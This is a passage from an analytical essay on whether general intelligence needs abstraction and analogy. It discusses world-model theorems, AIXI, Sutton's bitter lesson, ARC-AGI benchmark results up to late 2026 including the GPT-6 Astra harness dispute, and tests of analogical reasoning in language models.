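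Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action moves the environment to another state with some fixed probability, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent receives goals with up to n steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs in the right order, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

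Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door half the time, and that the agent's failure rate is 0.2. The estimate of that probability could be off by as much as 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, but by at most 0.08 if it can handle 101 steps. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore know their world more accurately.

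The proof shows how to extract the information. Suppose a different lever opens its door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this from the agent's behaviour.

1. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever ten times and make one of two predictions come true, "the door opens at most three times" or "the door opens more than three times". The agent must first press a red or a blue button to commit itself to one of them.
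2. An agent that wants to succeed presses the button for "more than three", which is much likelier.
3. The observer repeats the request with four, five, six and so on. At six the agent still chooses "more than". At seven it switches to "at most".
4. The switch at seven out of ten tells the observer that the probability is about 0.7.

An agent that had learned nothing about the lever could not place these bets well. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recipe on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recipe still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

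The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at what it does while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. But it would hardly count as general. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing up, and sixteen times as much for sliding down as for resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever, because climbing earns it nothing immediately.

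Other assumptions are more restrictive: the agent sees the whole state of its environment, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The real world satisfies none of these. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of them and extends the result to less general agents.

Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem is often cited for the same conclusion, that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under this theorem, any fixed rule of behaviour counts as a model, even doing the same thing in every state. Their own theorem avoids this problem because the observer recovers the actual probabilities.

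A world model need not contain any abstractions, though. In the test environment, a complete model could be a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and result. An agent with this table would satisfy the theorem without abstracting anything. The theorem therefore supports the need for abstraction only when combined with the argument from finite memory. In a world with as many states as an ARC grid, no agent could hold the table, so one that did well would have to store a compressed version. Builders of world models accept this in practice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

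Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Success at new goals also does not require full causal knowledge. If a lamp and a heater always switch on together, an agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. It needs that knowledge only if the situation changes, for example if someone removes the lamp. An earlier paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasises unforeseen situations, so it probably requires this stronger kind of knowledge.

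### An ideal agent with no module for analogy

Legg and Hutter's definition makes it possible to ask what the best agent would do if memory and computing power were unlimited. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high one because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 20 bits counts eight times as much as one with 23.

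The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests.

Hutter defined a theoretical agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. At every step it considers all the programs that could be producing its experience, rules out those that contradict what has happened so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI has no mechanism for making analogies and no list of concepts, but it favours short descriptions by construction.

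AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, which gives it something very like abstraction. Suppose its environment consists of the ten tasks that share a 120-bit procedure. A program that treats them as unrelated takes 2,000 bits, and one that reuses the procedure takes 1,020, so AIXI gives the second program 2^980 times as much weight. After a few tasks, it would approach the next one as though it had noticed what they have in common.

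AIXI is therefore a theoretical counterexample to the claim that any general intelligence must have analogy as a separate component. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm. Hutter also sees no reason why ideal intelligence should not have a simple description from which most of its traits emerge. A finite machine might need shortcuts that AIXI does not, and a mechanism for analogy could be one of them.

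Another objection is that compression appears in the ideal agent only because Legg and Hutter put it into the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter can reply that any measure has to favour some environments. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, if all environments counted equally, no agent would do better on average than any other, because every regularity an agent could exploit would have an equally weighted opposite. An agent can therefore be general only relative to some assumption about what the world is like, and simplicity is a natural one. This gives a reason to adopt the assumption but does not prove that the world is simple.

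### The bitter lesson

Even if a general system must compress, its designer still has to decide whether to build the abstractions in. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), thinks building them in is a mistake. He claims in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

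Deep Blue won at chess by search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in computer Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" helps at first but eventually holds systems back, and that researchers should build in only methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity.

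Sutton thinks a good system must find good approximations to an endlessly complex world, which is roughly what abstraction does. He objects to people choosing the approximations for it. His lesson is therefore evidence against the claim that a general system needs analogy or abstraction as a component, but it is compatible with the claim that every general system ends up with abstractions.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes the stronger hypothesis that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. An animal that eats fruit finds a different tree every day, so it must generalise from past trees.

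Their argument for learning also starts from finite capacity. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No agent could hold the knowledge needed for every possible life, so it has to learn what its own life requires. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded only for winning at Go. It discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory without anyone giving it those ideas.

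TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. The objection has some merit. If an agent learned to make analogies, Silver and colleagues could say that its environment rewarded analogies, and if it never did, that its environment did not demand them. AlphaZero is better evidence, but Go is a small world with fixed rules.

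A more practical objection concerns sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Silver and colleagues admit they offer no theoretical guarantee of it. Another article in TechTalks points out that reinforcement learning had required vast computing resources even in environments much simpler than the physical world, and that researchers sometimes had to simplify the environment or redesign the reward to make it work. If abstractions appear only after millions of lifetimes of trial and error, a system that relies on reward alone might be impossible to build in practice. It would also not be very intelligent by Chollet's definition. Even Legg and Hutter, who leave computing power out of their definition, include how quickly an agent learns from experience.

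Richens and colleagues make a more constructive version of the objection. They argue that since an agent that can handle long and varied goals will have to learn a world model anyway, designers might as well aim for one directly and gain better sample efficiency, planning and safety. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it doesn't show that designers must aim for a world model, because the theorem implies that an agent trained without an explicit one will learn an implicit one if it becomes capable enough.

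Sutton's own examples show that designers can build in some abstraction and leave the rest to learning. He allows that modern vision networks have convolution built in, which means they look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. A detector for a three-by-three pattern fits into a 30-by-30 grid in 784 positions. If each position had its own nine adjustable numbers, the network would need 7,056, but convolution uses the same nine everywhere. Convolution builds in the assumption that position often doesn't matter, which is an abstraction, though a much more general one than knowledge of edges or cylinders.

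Even this built-in structure may be unnecessary. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, note that the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also classify images. The transformer has much less of this structure built in. They observe that transformers learned language without the specialised machinery that many linguists had thought essential. But the transformers learned from far more words than any child hears. So sample efficiency is a good reason to build some structure in, but neither it nor the mathematics is a reason to think that a general system needs a dedicated mechanism for abstraction or analogy.

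### Would a machine's abstractions resemble ours?

Even if every general system has to compress, it might do so in ways that people would not recognise. Block describes a second machine that computes the movements of all the elementary particles in your body and uses the result to control a robot that behaves exactly as you would. It needs only a few laws of physics and a record of where the particles are, rather than a table of conversations. The laws are a highly compressed description of how things behave, yet they include no concept of a friend, a promise or philosophy. The machine may be impossible to build, but the example shows that a system could in principle compress the world without human concepts.

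Even among machines that people can build, which abstractions are useful depends on what the agent needs and can perceive. "Danger from above" is a good category for a squirrel but not for an elephant. Silver and colleagues expect that agents with different bodies and rewards would develop different abilities, as bats developed echolocation. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. A procedure that takes 120 bits in one programming language may be a single built-in command in another. Legg and Hutter point out that the choice of language changes a string's complexity (the length of its shortest description) by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to decide which of two short descriptions is shorter.

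The best argument that an AGI would share many of our concepts is that it could learn them from us. Lupyan and colleagues describe a vocabulary as a store of compressed abstractions developed over many generations. Anyone can learn number words, though few people could invent them. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. A network that learns to predict human language well therefore learns much of how people categorize the world. Lupyan and colleagues predict that systems trained without language would do worse at relational and analogical reasoning, though they add that the direct test would be to compare networks trained with and without language.

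If they are right, human concepts are a very efficient starting point, at least for a machine that can read, but it doesn't follow that every general system needs them. A machine that did people's jobs would have to keep track of the distinctions people care about, such as who owes money to whom, but it might work out those distinctions from categories that nobody has a word for.

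## What have the ARC puzzles shown about abstraction in AI?

If a finite machine can handle new situations only by finding rules that cover many cases, researchers can test for abstraction by giving it problems nobody has prepared it for. François Chollet created the best-known test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. For years AI systems failed most of its puzzles. In 2026 they solved over 90% of a much harder second version and reached a perfect score on a third, but researchers disagree about what this proves.

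### Testing skills that nobody has practised

If someone plays chess brilliantly, people conclude that she is clever, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some general ability to learn it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine, since its developers may have built in the skill or trained it in through practice. He concludes that a fair test should use only tasks that neither the machine nor its developers have seen, limit practice, and state what knowledge it assumes.

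ARC began with 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Chollet made most of them by hand, because a solver might reverse-engineer any program that generated them. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things, and they assume only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as that objects hold together and can bump into each other, that small numbers of things can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another.

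In one of the 2019 puzzles, the solver has to pick out the object that appears most often. In a simplified version, the first example grid might contain four blue crosses, two red blocks and a green L, and become a grid with a single blue cross. The second might contain one blue cross, two yellow blocks and three red Ls, and become a grid with a single red L. The crosses are the largest objects in both starting grids, so picking the largest object would give the wrong answer for the second.

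| Possible rule | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the blue object | Fits | Fails |
| Keep the largest object | Fits | Fails |
| Keep the object that appears most often | Fits | Fits |

The new grid contains two green crosses, a blue block and five grey Ts, so the answer is a grey T. No T appeared in the examples, so the solver cannot copy an earlier answer. She also has to choose the size of the answer grid and draw the T, and every square must be correct.

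The rule works because it depends only on how often each object appears, not on colour or size. This makes the puzzle a good test of conceptual abstraction but a less clear test of analogy. A solver might line up the two examples and see what they share, as Dedre Gentner describes, or might list possible rules and cross off those that fail, without comparing the examples with each other.

Chollet expected that a machine with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but called this highly speculative. He warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts that require no intelligence, and that nobody had checked whether scores on them predict anything else. The early evidence that people could solve the puzzles was also limited. It came from three people with high IQs, at least one of whom had solved each puzzle.

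### From 20% to 91%

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force, trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this approach dominated for the next three years. Simply making language models bigger did not help much. Even in March 2026, the newest models did badly on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, if they had to answer without working through the problem.

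Scores rose when systems began to do more computation on each puzzle. In test-time training, a neural network adjusts its connections by practising on a puzzle's examples before solving it. The Foundation calls this the breakthrough technique of its 2024 competition, during which the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, did better still. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power.

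ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which solvers often have to combine or apply in sequence. People take about five minutes on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. AI scores fell sharply. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists the team MindsAI at 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 12.64% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The 2025 winners, from the chip company NVIDIA, reached 24%.

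The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but an average person working alone could score well below that. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on that year's competition, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. A puzzle usually counts as solvable if at least two people solve it.

By December 2025, ARC Prize had measured scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq. As The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains, Poetiq's system gets a language model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, and has the model fix any errors. A program that turns every example grid into the right answer is an explicit rule that anyone can read.

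On 4 December 2026, the Foundation announced that four teams had passed the 85% needed for its Grand Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of an open language model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. This is weak evidence against the idea that machines lacked one special mechanism for abstraction.

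### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers wanted each game to be really new, so they used description length to check for overlap between games. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar, because a player could reuse most of what worked in one to solve the other.

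The score measures action efficiency, which is how many moves a player needs compared with people. The Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished it. A system that blindly tries everything therefore scores badly even if it eventually wins, but thinking time does not affect the score. At least two people solved each game without training, while the best AI models scored below 1% when the test came out.

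To find out why models did so badly, the Foundation's staff reviewed 160 recorded games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The most common problem, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, was that a model noticed what an action did but never used this to understand the game as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way round and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

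Other failures came from making analogies. Both models kept explaining unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other famous ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to smash bricks. The models built theories of how a game worked from a visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing them. Gick and Holyoak's students had the opposite problem of overlooking a useful analogy, between the fortress and the tumour, but a system that sees analogies everywhere and cannot tell the good ones from the bad is no better off.

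Winning a level could also mislead a model. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough to clear that way. The second level required pushing objects into places that matched their shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking and never recovered.

According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 had the wrong compression, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a short explanation and acted on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 thought of more explanations, including some correct ones, but did not settle on one. In one game it identified a mirror effect, then moved on to Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is somewhat weaker because its official runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted the model to explain itself.

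### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute about its score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines, among other things, what the model retains between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for Astra, and Faisal gives those for the later models.

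| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The best result with the standard harness belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2%.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with an adapter, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. She argues that Sol's score should be compared with the 62.7% Astra scored with the standard harness. She adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was switched off, much higher than its score with the standard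 harness and maximum reasoning.

Constantin is right that the harness makes a large difference, but the adapter contains no solutions, and the same model plays in both cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, during an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that all of a company's customers can use. That seems sensible, because people remember their recent thoughts as they play, and it would be odd to compare them only with a model that doesn't retain its own.

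The standard harness may still be the stricter test of abstraction, because the model has to decide which parts of its experience to write down. Astra's notes probably left out things it later needed, since the adapter helped so much. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too, and now publishes both scores.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even once it could win.

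A run can be efficient in moves and still be expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus bonuses. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. ARC Prize counts only moves because they measure how much experience a player needs, which matters most in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

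Astra's notes are the most direct evidence of abstraction. It made up a compact notation for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of mechanisms that Astra identified by colour. A full picture of the game has 4,096 squares in 16 possible colours, or 16,384 bits. The first note has 37 characters, or about 300 bits as ordinary text, and leaves out most of the picture while keeping what the next decision depends on.

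ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, added one for combat when it met guards, and later added another for guards that move. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. A similar check could have helped Opus 4.7, which kept clicking on things because it mistakenly believed that clicking had won it the first level.

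### Far analogies on the same grids

Ruqi Chen, Zilei Wang and Wei Wang argue that ARC's puzzles rarely need analogies to distant domains, because a solver can usually find the rule in colours, shapes and positions. *ARCANA*, the benchmark they published in October 2026, has 200 puzzles on the same kind of grid, but with rules borrowed from things like pulleys, tides and candles burning down.

In one puzzle, teal squares stand for ice, blue squares for cold water and red squares for hot water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both turn into cold water. The number of squares stays the same, so ten of ice and ten of hot water become twenty of cold. A solver who thinks of melting can guess most of this immediately instead of having to work it out from the examples.

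The researchers tested four language models and 80 undergraduates, who gave 1,659 answers. Under strict marking, an answer with even one wrong square counted as wrong.

| Solver | Attempts at each puzzle | Correct under strict marking |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, on average | 1 | 58.35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 48.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29.19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 18.66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7.18% |

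A model got credit if any of its 12 attempts succeeded, so the table understates the human lead. About another tenth of the students' answers had the right idea, with mistakes in only one or two places. As in ARC-AGI-2, the share of puzzles that at least two people solved was much higher, at 93.5%.

But all four models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers ran them with default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so its 7.18% here may be partly due to the settings. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

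Chen and colleagues also asked the students what each puzzle reminded them of. Students who named the right thing were more likely to solve the puzzle, with a correlation (phi) of 0.391. The other published figures imply that about 71% of the answers with a correct analogy were right, compared with about 9% of those with a wrong one. These percentages leave out answers with small slips. The correlation is not higher because most students found the right analogy, and many of them then made mistakes in applying it.

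It is harder to tell whether the analogy helped the students find the rule. They could describe the puzzle before or after solving it, so a student might think of melting ice only after working out that teal squares turn blue next to red ones. Some puzzles don't need the analogy. One is based on Kepler's second law, which says that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of the six students who tried it succeeded, but a student who had never heard of Kepler could solve it by noticing that the purple area stays the same size. A single researcher marked both the answers and the analogies. A better test would use Gick and Holyoak's method of giving half the students a hint, such as "think of melting".

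The models showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the pulleys in every pulley puzzle and solved 67% of them, while GPT-5.2 recognised them in none and solved none. This suggested that building analogy-making into a system might help it do better, so Chen and colleagues made ConceptSIR, which borrows concept slippage from Hofstadter and Mitchell's Copycat.

1. Gemini 3 Pro looks at a puzzle and suggests what it might depict, on the basis of its colours, shapes, movement and overall appearance.
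2. The system asks for related concepts, so that it does not get stuck on its first idea.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system runs the programs on the examples.
4. The system revises the programs and the ideas behind them, and checks that the final answer looks like one a person would accept.

ConceptSIR solved nine of 17 puzzles that the models had mostly failed. On one puzzle, about beads falling into a container, it had to add the idea that beads pile up. The result suggests that deliberately generating analogies can help, but the experiment was small. Chen and colleagues ran each puzzle once and did not compare ConceptSIR with the same two models revising their programs equally often without the slippage step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

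### Abstraction, preparation or the wrong test?

The simplest explanation for the rising scores is that the puzzles required abstraction and AI systems acquired it. Developers could not store answers to puzzles they had never seen, and many of the successful systems put their rules in a form that people can inspect. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, Frieder's agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the hypotheses they have ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. A rule that gives the right answers might still differ from the one the designer intended. ConceptARC, a set of puzzles grouped by concept, can help detect such differences.

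The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls Astra's notes vindicating. The notes support the view, which Forbus, Liang and Rabkina also hold, that explicit statements about how things are related are very useful for solving new problems. They give much less support to the idea that engineers must build in the symbols, because Astra invented its own notation. But outsiders know little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so they cannot be sure how much of this ability OpenAI designed.

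A less flattering explanation is that developers prepared their models for the test. The Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta in its reasoning. These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, and repeat this millions of times. In 2019 Chollet had tried to choose tasks that would be hard to prepare for in this way.

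Even without such practice, ARC-AGI-1 may have been less novel than it looked. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only the puzzles and reached 44% in an hour and a half. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a solver mainly has to recombine familiar ideas. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

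A network trained on a million puzzles still needs abstraction. It cannot have seen every secret puzzle, so to solve them it must have learned something general, such as how to count objects or combine two rules. But so much training weakens the claim that the network learns efficiently, and efficiency matters more under Chollet's definition of intelligence than under Legg and Hutter's. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves within a game, not the training beforehand.

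Astra's result is harder to attribute to preparation alone. The designers rejected games that resembled each other, kept the test games out of public view, and could follow Astra as it worked out the rules. But the best score on the test rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games of the same general kind. The hypothesis would gain support if Astra were much worse at learning unfamiliar things that are nothing like a grid game, such as the customs of a new workplace.

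Other critics think the puzzles never tested what general intelligence needs. ARC Prize partly agrees. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and when Astra almost reached one, it wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explains that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it is planning tests of open-ended innovation. Marcus likewise expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained about the newer model's mistakes in the same month it scored 100%.

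In its April 2026 paper, the Foundation described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations as "still well outside our reach", and said a key reason reasoning models fell short of AGI was their limited ability to deal with new domains. Astra then learned new games with fewer moves than most people. Although one could accuse the Foundation of changing its standard, it is at least being consistent, because it had also said in advance that saturating the test would not settle whether a system was AGI.

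The puzzles are relevant to general intelligence because ordinary people can learn a small, unfamiliar game without instructions, and a machine that couldn't do this would lack the breadth of human abilities. In the spring of 2026, sceptics could cite ARC-AGI-3 as a clear example of something people could do and AI could not, but they no longer can. Chollet designed the puzzles to require abstraction, however, so solving them cannot show whether other kinds of intelligent behaviour require it too. To find out, one would have to study machines that do a wide range of ordinary work and see whether any of them manages without abstraction.

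## When a language model solves an analogy, has it made one?

Test scores show whether a system's answers are right, but the dispute over analogy is largely about how the system reaches them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, warns that we cannot infer the method from the score. Concluding that a system is generally intelligent because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A student with a perfect exam score may have known the subject or had the answer key.

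Roitblat applies the point to the ARC puzzles by imagining developers who generate every grid pattern the puzzles' assumptions allow and pay people to label each one with the changes it could illustrate. A program that looked up the labels would solve the puzzles, but the people would have done all the abstracting. The set of labeled patterns, like Ned Block's table of conversations, would be impossibly large. But a weaker version of the worry is realistic, because developers can prepare a model for a test in less extreme ways.

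The fallacy is easy to commit with a single test, but researchers can choose tests that the rival methods would fail. Similarly, an empty jar is good evidence against one member of a family if it was on a shelf that only she can reach. Researchers have tried to test language models this way by altering familiar problems, asking models for the rule behind an answer, and intervening inside the networks.

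### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy problem, including a text version of Raven's matrices and letter-string puzzles like those that Copycat solved. They gave the model no training on these tasks. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies. Holyoak had argued in 2008 that only humans reason about relations in this way.

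The letter-string puzzles were imperfect evidence because the ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) describes how Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by keeping the puzzles but shuffling the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse, while people did about as well as before, so Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models' skill was less general than people's.

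Suppose a puzzle gives the order of the alphabet as m, q, a, t, z. If mqa changes to mqt, what does qat change to? The last letter becomes its successor, so the answer is qaz. A solver who used the English alphabet by mistake would answer qau, since u follows t. That answer is wrong, but the solver has made the right analogy and then looked up the successor in the wrong alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original claim along these lines in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They let a language model write and run short programs for side tasks such as counting positions in the list, and it did better on the shuffled alphabets. The model still had to work out what had changed in the example and decide what to look up, though a sceptic can object that the programs solved part of the problem. A person might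 do the looking-up by running a finger along the printed alphabet.

Failing a test does not reveal the method either. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) tested Llama 2, an open language model. It scored 12.9% on a text version of a matrix test, where chance was 12.5%, and below chance on problems about which objects switch on a light. After the researchers retrained only its input layer, which turns words into the numbers that the rest of the network works on, the model became nearly perfect on both.

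Yun and colleagues compare this with a database that accepts queries in only one programming language but can still have abstract rules. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the retraining used thousands of examples and the new input layer may contain part of the solution. When the researchers moved retrained layers to related matrix problems, a layer trained on randomly shuffled answers helped almost as much as one trained on correct answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from familiarity with the vocabulary rather than the logic.

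In November 2026 Long and colleagues reported testing five newer models on 1,200 problems each, using a shuffled alphabet. The problems covered six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or repairing an error in it. Neighbouring letters in a string were adjacent in that alphabet in half of the problems and two places apart in the other half, as m, a and z are in the example above.

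| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In an earlier study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, people scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. Four of the five models scored higher than that, and GLM-5.3 scored lower. Several of the models had trouble repairing a sequence, for instance changing mqzt to mqat. With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 did this correctly 48% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 3% of the time.

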